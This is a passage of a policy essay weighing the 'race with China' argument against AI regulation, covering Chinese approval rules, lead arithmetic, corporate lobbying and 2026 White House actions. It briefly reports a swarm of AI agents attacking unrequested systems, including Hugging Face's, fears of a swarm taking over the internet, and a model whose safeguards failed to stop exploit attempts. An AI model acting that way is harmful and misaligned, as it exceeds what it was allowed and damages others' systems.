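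The process soon became faster. Eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri cites ERNIE Bot's delay to show that China's rules are strict, then cites later approvals that took only weeks to show that oversight needn't delay a release. The system may have started slowly and improved, but in that case ERNIE Bot's six-month wait was not typical.

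It is hard to tell how strictly Beijing enforces the rules. The approval figures don't show how many models regulators rejected or how many companies changed a product to win approval. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's policymaking is opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive drafts. In the final version of the 2023 rules, regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that companies could not realistically meet. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

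The security assessments also seem to have a different purpose from the tests in American safety bills. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks, but Moonshot still planned to release the model's weights within days. Sacks was wrong to suggest that China leaves its developers alone, but it is plausible that China is strict about political content and much less strict about dangerous capabilities.

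China's experience is also the closest thing to a real test of requiring approval before release. Chinese developers stayed within months of the leading American models while subject to that requirement. They might have been closer without it, but a process that takes a few weeks clearly did not stop them from competing.

### What does Beijing want?

A few weeks' delay to an American model matters less if China's leaders mainly want to use AI throughout the economy than if they are racing to build AGI first. There is good evidence that they care a lot about adoption. The official headline on Xi Jinping's remarks to the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 called for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications". The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies have prioritized open models built on "good enough" technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung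 (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

Other evidence suggests that China is competing to build the most advanced AI. In 2018 Xi told officials to take the high ground in "critical and core AI technologies", and in 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party's newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any recent flagship model from its main Chinese rivals. It would have had little reason to do so if it were content with cheap, adequate models.

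China's focus on applications may also be partly due to a shortage of chips. DW describes it as a response to American limits on high-end chips, so it could change if China got more of them. Xi has called for both applications and mastery, but this doesn't show what he would do if he thought AGI was close. The evidence suggests that adoption has been the main goal so far, but it is too weak to justify a policy that would fail badly if Beijing changed course.

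It also gives Washington a reason not to provoke that change. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could start the race it fears.

### Does speed bring security?

The case for staying ahead is clearest in cybersecurity. If American models find software flaws that Chinese models can't, American companies and agencies can fix those flaws before an attacker with a Chinese model finds them. The four to seven months that UK AISI estimates is enough time to repair a lot of software. Many strategists expect similar advantages in intelligence and military planning, and some share Amodei's belief that a temporary lead could become a lasting one.

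Abiri accepts that a year's lead might justify sacrificing safeguards if it brought decisive benefits. But he argues that rivals will soon have the same dangerous abilities, and that racing without safeguards creates new risks in the meantime.

The cyber results partly support him. With their safeguards turned off to measure their full ability, the American models were much better at hacking than K3. The models most worth racing to build are therefore also the ones most worth testing before they go on sale. During testing, a developer could give defenders early access so that they could start fixing flaws before criminals could use the model.

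Abiri's discussion of disinformation is less helpful. He recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure by social media platforms, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Most of these are rules for platforms and would do little to slow the training of a frontier model, so they are a poor test of the trade-off between speed and safety. A foreign propagandist could also run a Chinese open-weight model without complying with an American rule on developers.

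Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to AGI. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because each side could misjudge the other's strength or fear a sudden disadvantage. Or people might lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. The risk of losing the race is a reason for speed as well as caution, because a country that slows down alone is more likely to lose. Losing control of AI, by contrast, would harm the winner too.

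Researchers dispute how likely that is and how much a particular test would help. Abiri overstates the risk when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the release of AGI that nobody can control. Supporters of the China argument also overstate their case if they count every month of lead as a gain in security without asking what the country would do with it.

### An illustration: eight months and a 30-day test

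The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the United States leads China by eight months, or 240 days, and a new law requires a 30-day test before a developer releases a frontier model. The remaining lead is

L − n × d × (1 − s)

where L is the lead at the start, n is the number of model generations that the test holds up, d is the delay in each, and s is the share of the delay that passes on to Chinese developers because they learn from American models. Setting s to zero gives the China argument its best case.

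If the test delays only the release, engineers can start on the next model while they wait. The lead in released models falls once, from 240 days to 210, and stays there even if every later release is also 30 days late. The lead inside the laboratory doesn't change, unless delayed sales leave less money for the next training run.

The delays add up if work on each model can't start until the previous one has passed its test. Developers would then lose 120 days, or half the lead, over four generations and the entire lead over eight.

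A developer can also test unfinished versions during training, and might then need only five more days for final checks. That would reduce the lead to 235 days, although the tests would still cost money and take staff time.

The table repeats the calculation with Raschka's shorter estimate of 93 days and adds two other rules for comparison.

| Rule | Starting from 240 days | Starting from 93 days |
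|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty that delays nothing | 240 | 93 |
| Testing alongside development, with five days of final checks | 235 | 88 |
| 30-day delay to release only | 210 | 63 |
| 30 days lost in each of four generations | 120 | China leads by 27 |
| The same, with half the delay passed on to China | 180 | 33 |
| One-year halt that China does not join | China leads by 125 | China leads by 272 |

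The test's result depends most on whether the delay compounds. A single delay to release leaves the United States ahead even with the shorter lead, but a compounding delay would then put it behind China. If the lead were only a couple of weeks, as some people concluded after Kimi K3, even a single delay would put China's public models ahead, though its laboratories might still be behind.

Legislators can influence whether the delay compounds. It stays close to a single delay if a developer can keep training and use the new model internally during the test. Forbidding internal use brings it closer to a compounding delay because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. But internal use has dangers, such as theft of the model or damage by a system its developers don't fully control. So the rule that slows developers least may leave out some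 of the risks that safety advocates care about most.

The table also counts only lost time and leaves out the harm that a rule might prevent. Even a small chance of preventing a disaster could justify a test that runs alongside development. A year-long halt by one country would need a far larger benefit to justify it, unless China agreed to stop too.

The China argument is a serious objection to a unilateral halt and a reason to keep required tests short and predictable, but it is a weak objection to reporting requirements. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state reporting requirements along with the states' other AI laws.

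## How do corporate interests strengthen the security frame?

The moratorium may have come close to passing partly because many officials treat AI policy as a question of national security that outranks ordinary questions of consumer protection or competition. Within this security frame, a rule that might help China looks dangerous even if nobody has worked out how much delay it would cause.

Companies benefit from encouraging the security frame because it helps them win military contracts and lighter rules. But defense officials worried about China before most of the lobbying began. The evidence that companies steered this worry toward policies they wanted is stronger than the evidence that they created it.

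### Securitization theory

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker claims that something people value, usually a state or a way of life, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker then asks an audience to accept an exceptional measure, one that breaks the normal rules of politics, such as emergency powers or unusual secrecy. If the audience refuses, the attempt at securitization fails.

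On their account, an attempt is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and the threat has features people already find alarming, such as tanks massing at a border. Both conditions matter for AI. The head of an AI company knows things about the technology that most officials don't, and China's real progress makes warnings about China easier to believe.

Buzan and his colleagues thought securitization was usually a failure to handle an issue through normal politics. But the theory doesn't settle whether a threat is real, and people can securitize real and imaginary dangers in the same way. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, gives reasons why treating AI as a security matter could be justified. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, for example, and software is harder to keep inside a country's borders than missiles.

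### Alexandr Wang's "AI War"

Alexandr Wang was the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. On 21 January 2025, the day after he attended President Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. According to Transformer, it read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and a QR code below the text linked to a letter. Wang warned in the letter that China's AI capabilities were surging and America risked falling behind, and he offered a five-point plan for winning.

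Most of the theory's elements are easy to find here. Wang was the speaker, and he addressed the new president in a letter that the newspaper's readers would also see. Transformer groups the letter with arguments that Wang and other technology executives had made for years, including the claim that China is an existential threat to American democracy.

The exceptional measure is harder to find. Wang had also told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that the country that brought new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. Scale AI and Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, pushed for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Congress votes on that budget every year, so the companies were using the language of war to request money through the usual procedure. The researchers He and Heeks call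 such language militarization, and distinguish it from securitization.

Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The ad shows a contractor promoting a view that had been good for business, though it came too late to influence those budget requests. Wang may still be sincere, since someone who fears China might well choose to work for the Pentagon.

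The ad probably didn't change Trump's mind either. Two days later, he signed the executive order that began the AI Action Plan, and his staff had probably drafted the order already. Scale AI had a more direct connection to the White House through Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at the company and one of Trump's top AI appointees.

Palantir also spoke of war to investors. In February 2025, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Such talk might lead analysts to expect the Pentagon to buy more software.

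### From companies to officials and back

Corporate interests could strengthen the security frame through a feedback loop. Companies supply officials with claims and expertise, and people from the companies take government jobs. Officials adopt the companies' wording, and the companies then cite official policy to support their requests. A claim repeated this way can seem to have several independent sources when it has only one.

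Officials rely on companies partly because AI is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government can't count AI capabilities as it counts planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. The companies that build the systems therefore know more than the officials who must judge the threat. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on international political economy theory to argue that states often have more incentive to rely on powerful corporations than to constrain them.

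The Pentagon relies on the frontier developers. In 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). A government that wants these companies' models for its armed forces has a reason not to slow them down. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that the boom in military and dual-use technology may lead to the AI industry being treated more as a matter of national security.

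People also carry ideas into government, and under President Biden many of them came from think tanks. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces key work on the October 2022 chip controls to people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. They included Jason Matheny, who had worked for Eric Schmidt's AI commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House technology advisers.

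CSET's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Calling these ties simply corporate influence would be misleading, because the foundation focused on catastrophic risk. At least one idea moved from a think tank to a company. Dario Amodei credited his "entente strategy" to a draft from RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

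The links to companies are more direct under President Trump. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President Vance had worked for an investment firm owned by Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

These connections seem to affect what officials do about China more than whether they worry about it. Officials in both administrations talked about a race, but Biden's restricted chip sales to China, as Anthropic wanted, while Trump's later allowed more, as Nvidia wanted. The appointees also sometimes disagree with AI companies. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", although Sam Altman had told Bloomberg that AGI would probably be developed during Trump's term.

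Politicians in both parties now talk about AI as a race. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned of new threats from AI without safeguards but insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it, as Abiri notes. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, told Cruz's hearing in May that "we want to win against China". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

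It's hard to show that politicians learned this language from companies. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article, which referred to an earlier essay by Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state. But the industry was also involved early. After Beijing published its AI plan in 2017, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the contest was at least as important as the space race.

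Companies' use of official policy is easier to document. OpenAI began its March 2025 submission by quoting Trump's executive order. Lobbyists ordinarily quote officials' words back to them, but here officials saw a company with technical expertise affirm their premise, even though repeating the order added no evidence for it.

Some evidence supports each part of the loop, but nobody appears to have traced a single claim through the whole loop. The closest example is Schmidt's move from Google to the official AI commission and then to its private successor. According to the AI Now Institute, the successor called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". Describing platforms this way makes breaking one up look like weakening the state.

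The United States and China may reinforce each other's security framing in a similar way. Zeng, whose work He and Heeks review, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security issue to mobilize local officials, companies and the public. Some critics think American talk of a threat encourages this. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that one Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to advocate safety measures. If those advocates lose, American companies can cite the result as further evidence that China won't slow down.

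### Research on who promoted the race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, writes that the supposed US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him at length. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the story is in the West. He adds that people increasingly use the story to justify policies that benefit AI companies.

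Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, but he calls it a fiction that China is already competing for such a lasting advantage.

He bases this largely on how people in the two countries describe AI, so his conclusion depends on how well public statements reveal what China's leaders want. David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House, partly disagrees. He told the Brookings podcast that in the United States the race is more of an after-the-fact rationalization for policies. But he thinks China does have a political and economic drive that "revolves around a race", and that some people on both sides sincerely believe there is one.

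Ó hÉigeartaigh was concerned about race rhetoric before the lobbying of 2025. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that such rhetoric could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. The paper also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of its ambitions.

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology actors as "power brokers" in the race. Liu's article for Transformer, based largely on the paper, traces a history through cases such as Wang's ad and OpenAI's submission. Such cases are good evidence that companies made the argument and stood to gain from it, but they can't show how often officials would have made the same decisions anyway.

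Two of the four authors have ties to Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a funder with a stake in the story. It funds Transformer, which Hashim edits, and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It also funded CSET and RAND, which Liu names among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. The connection is less worrying because Liu discloses the funding and the article covers the foundation and Anthropic as well as their opponents.

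Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry ideas in what senators said at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The hearings included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, and Leach grouped short passages by theme. Industry witnesses and senators often shared the beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies' AI served the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

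The best evidence that senators borrowed from companies concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

The evidence on China is weaker. Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had presented it. But Chris Coons, the senator quoted on China, spoke at the first hearing. The industry witnesses quoted on China and the American lead testified at the third and fifth, so Coons can't have learned the idea from their testimony, though he may have heard it from companies elsewhere.

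Assigning passages to themes also takes judgment, and Leach is openly critical of the industry. The paper says ten of 16 participants represented industry, but elsewhere it counts 21 witnesses, which would make ten just under half.

He and Heeks reviewed major policy documents and 62 academic publications from 2024 or earlier that discussed an "AI cold war". They conclude that state actors and policy experts largely drive the framing because these groups see AI as vital to national security. Critics in the same literature add that the framing serves technology companies and defense contractors. Searching for "AI cold war" misses work that describes the rivalry in other words, and the review covers only what other writers argue. Still, its conclusion casts some doubt on the idea that companies invented the threat.

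### Would officials have worried anyway?

Officials had their own reasons to worry about China. The first Trump administration called it a "strategic competitor" in the 2017 National Security Strategy, and the Biden administration largely kept that view. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. China's armed forces were also shifting toward what they call "intelligentized warfare".

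The scholar Michael Horowitz also warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy had when the aircraft carrier arrived. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how policy thinking in 2021 and 2022 first focused on the misuse of advanced AI in general, then on China. This led to the chip controls of October 2022.

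The chip controls cost Nvidia sales, which is good evidence that officials weren't simply doing what companies wanted. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed strengthening the controls. Both the controls and the unpublished order that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 come closer to an exceptional measure than a larger Pentagon budget does.

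Officials can hold a view independently and still be wrong. He and Heeks quote a reminder that Americans based Cold War policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which turned out to be fictional. Chinese AI models, by contrast, have come within months of the best American models, so China is a real competitor, whatever its leaders intend.

But fear of China doesn't explain every policy that companies have attached to it. Worry about the Chinese military is an obvious reason to restrict chips or buy better weapons, but a less direct reason to allow free training data or block a state law on software that screens job applicants. Companies and their trade groups made many of these less direct connections in writing, and this is where their influence is easiest to see. Sacks described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and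 you can get it done." The defeat of the moratorium shows that she was exaggerating, but companies clearly thought the tactic was worth trying.

### Telling conviction from convenience

An executive who fears China and one who only wants lighter rules can use the same words. Their companies' behavior gives some clues about their motives.

One way to judge a company's motives is to check whether it wanted a policy before the threat it now cites appeared. OpenAI, for example, requested preemption before DeepSeek released R1. But a company may have feared such a threat for as long as it has wanted the policy. Its motives are clearer when it changes its reason but keeps the same request, as OpenAI did when it recast its copyright request as a matter of beating China.

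Companies that cite China to oppose regulation give better evidence of conviction if they also accept losses for the same reason. If China is dangerous enough to justify dropping a safety rule, it should also justify giving up some sales or spending more to prevent the theft of models. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Lisa Su of AMD says that her company's most advanced chips should be under export controls, although she wants American technology to spread abroad. This counts slightly in her favor, but the controls were already law, so she gave up little by supporting them. Amodei of Anthropic said at the same event that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", but he gave up even less because Anthropic doesn't sell chips.

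Doing business with China raises doubts about a company that calls the country a mortal threat. Some observers cited by He and Heeks accuse Schmidt of warning policymakers about China to get government funding while seeking connections and investments in the Chinese AI industry. If they are right, he either thought those investments were harmless or didn't fully believe his own warnings. Nvidia is more consistent because it openly says that selling chips to China is good for the United States.

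The hardest test of a company's sincerity is whether it will accept a rule that binds only itself. A company that supports an industry-wide law may expect it to hurt competitors more, but it gains no such advantage from restraining itself alone. Anthropic's promise to pause came close to passing this test, but the company dropped the promise in February 2026. Failing the test is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

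A person can sincerely believe the security argument and also profit when others accept it. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, which Transformer says manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Someone who believed the essay would invest that way, so officials can't use his investments to judge whether the forecast is right. But the fund does give him a financial reason to keep others believing it.

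## Does the argument outlast the companies that made it?

Two episodes in 2026 gave a rough test of whether officials cited China only because AI companies had taught them to. If so, they would have less reason to do it once those companies wanted something else. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a voluntary system for testing new models before release, and President Trump postponed it, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. In September, the heads of four leading developers said that AI should advance more slowly, and Trump rejected the idea.

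The China argument remained in use after some companies stopped making it, but it always had some industry support. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House job in March, took it to the president in May. When Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, he included part of the argument in his own proposal.

### The order Trump postponed in May

Officials began work on the order after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, and chose to limit its release. Several agencies then spent weeks negotiating the text, as Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

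Most of the leaked draft dealt with the government's own cyber defenses. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the section on AI developers "conspicuously hands-off". A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give agencies and selected partners access for up to 90 days before release, so they could find and fix security flaws. The drafters added that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance.

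This was close to the voluntary testing that OpenAI had offered in March 2025, although it had wanted preemption and liability protections in return. OpenAI supported the outline of the order, and Kahn reports that Anthropic also favored the voluntary vetting.

The White House called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

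*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, Politico, 2026) gives the fullest account of the lobbying. Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a voluntary system might become mandatory. White House officials had briefed him that week and thought he supported the order. One of them said Sacks called the president that morning without telling anyone and "derailed it".

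Other people in the industry had asked to change the order rather than stop it. They wanted the government to review models for 14 days instead of 90, and at least some wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews.

The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are in dispute. Semafor reported that both men helped persuade the White House to call off the order, and the Washington Post gave a similar account. Musk replied that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

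How much China mattered to Trump's decision is also unclear. A source told Axios that Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Trump may have wanted to drop the order anyway and chosen China as the best-sounding reason. That choice would still be some evidence of the argument's standing, because a president with no company to promote thought it was a good enough public explanation.

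The argument was a weak objection to the order itself because any developer that considered a 90-day wait dangerous could have refused to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the wait was a real drawback and that voluntary programs can become mandatory, but they think the security benefits outweighed these concerns.

### The order Trump signed in June

Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured a 30-day window and that companies still did not have to share information about their latest models.

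The following week, Sacks warned against overregulation and put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). By that estimate, if a review delayed only a model's release, 90 days would use up a third to a half of the lead. The 30-day window would use up 11 to 17 percent, and the 14 days that some companies wanted would use up 5 to 8 percent. Measured this way, the China argument was a decent reason to shorten the review, which is roughly what happened.

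Companies also helped revive the order. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a WIRED story, reports that executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials the White House couldn't put off an order forever because models were only getting more powerful. Anthropic publicly called the new order an important step in "strengthening America's leadership in AI". Even a company that wanted more oversight defended it to this administration as a way of staying ahead.

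The administration worried much less about delays that it imposed itself. In May, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, citing national security. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department imposed its license requirement on Anthropic's strongest models. Both measures held back an American developer more directly than a voluntary review would have. Officials who say that a rule must not slow American companies can't easily explain why case-by-case orders may do so, unless they really object to rules that limit their own discretion.

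The China argument had a strong following in the administration, but not every official supported it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Politico later found three camps among senior staff, one of which wanted light regulation so that the industry could compete with China (TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI*, 2026). Outside government, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to test and approve powerful models before release.

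### What the executives meant by slowing down

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. The table gives their words as quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Executive | Wording on 12 September | Condition about China |
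|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None in the quoted words |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | None in the quoted words |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | None in the quoted words |

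Only Amodei explained what he meant at any length. He wrote that pacing meant developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, without halting training or technical progress. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

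His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

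The condition about China applies to the second step. Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. This version of the China argument rules out a slowdown longer than the lead but allows a shorter one.

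Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. On his own terms, the democracies could not provide that much time with a lead of eight months or less. They would need either an agreement with China or the much longer lead that Anthropic hoped to gain from tighter chip controls.

Besides giving his endorsement, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI too, according to 华尔街见闻 (2026), a Chinese financial news site. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis made no specific commitments for their companies, at least in the statements Berkowitz quotes.

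### The reply from Trump and Sacks

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

Trump did not say what winning meant or how much delay would erase the country's lead. He also did not address Amodei's condition, under which the United States would have stayed ahead. A good reply would have been that even a slowdown shorter than the lead might be a bad idea, since nobody knows the lead exactly and a country that uses up most of it has little margin for error.

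Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but here Sacks meant that the leading developers wanted rules that would protect them from competitors.

The dare is awkward for both sides. Each developer could slow down by itself, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also points out. But Sacks had spent years warning that American restraint would let China catch up. If he believed any slowdown was dangerous, he should not have wanted the two companies to prove their sincerity by slowing down.

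### The lawsuit

Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They claimed that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then get less or pay more. Four separate public statements are not necessarily an agreement, and the suit may fail. But the suit made the second step of Amodei's plan riskier, since any private meeting to settle the details could become evidence. Developers also had a stronger reason to ask for a law, which would bind them all without any agreement between them. A company that did not want to slow down now had a respectable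 excuse for not doing so.

The government could reduce this risk without making anyone slow down. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. An administration that objected only to forcing developers to slow down could have granted the waiver and let them choose. Officials might refuse it because they thought even a voluntary slowdown would help China, or simply because they distrusted agreements between large companies.

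### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026).

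The administration gave the executives some of the oversight they had asked for but no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the year to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

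The Accord could help or hurt the case for restraint. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, who would make it possible to verify a later agreement on pace. Its signatories also include Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders had not joined the September appeal. But opponents of a law can cite a voluntary agreement as evidence that legislation is unnecessary. In May, Sacks had already told Trump that reviews were unnecessary because companies were cooperating. The administration circulated a draft order for a stronger form of self-regulation, which would create a self-regulatory organization for the most advanced developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on the order has stalled.

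### Talking to China

The third step of the China argument, that Chinese developers would continue regardless, is weaker if the two governments can agree on anything. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei praised these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November.

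A hotline would let one government tell the other about a dangerous event after it had begun, but it would not slow anyone's AI development. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow served the same purpose and did not limit either side's missiles. The main value of an AI hotline for restraint is that officials on both sides have accepted that an AI accident could hurt them both, which makes a later agreement on testing somewhat easier to imagine.

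Beijing may also doubt the American companies' motives. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the executives' appeal an attempt at "maintaining market dominance". The newspaper had an obvious interest in saying so, but the accusation is easy to make because Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". To Beijing, that looks like an invitation to slow down from a country that is also trying to keep China behind.

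In the November essay, he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed legislation including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. So the developer asking most publicly for a slower pace still uses competition with China to reject a halt.

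### Did the executives expect a refusal?

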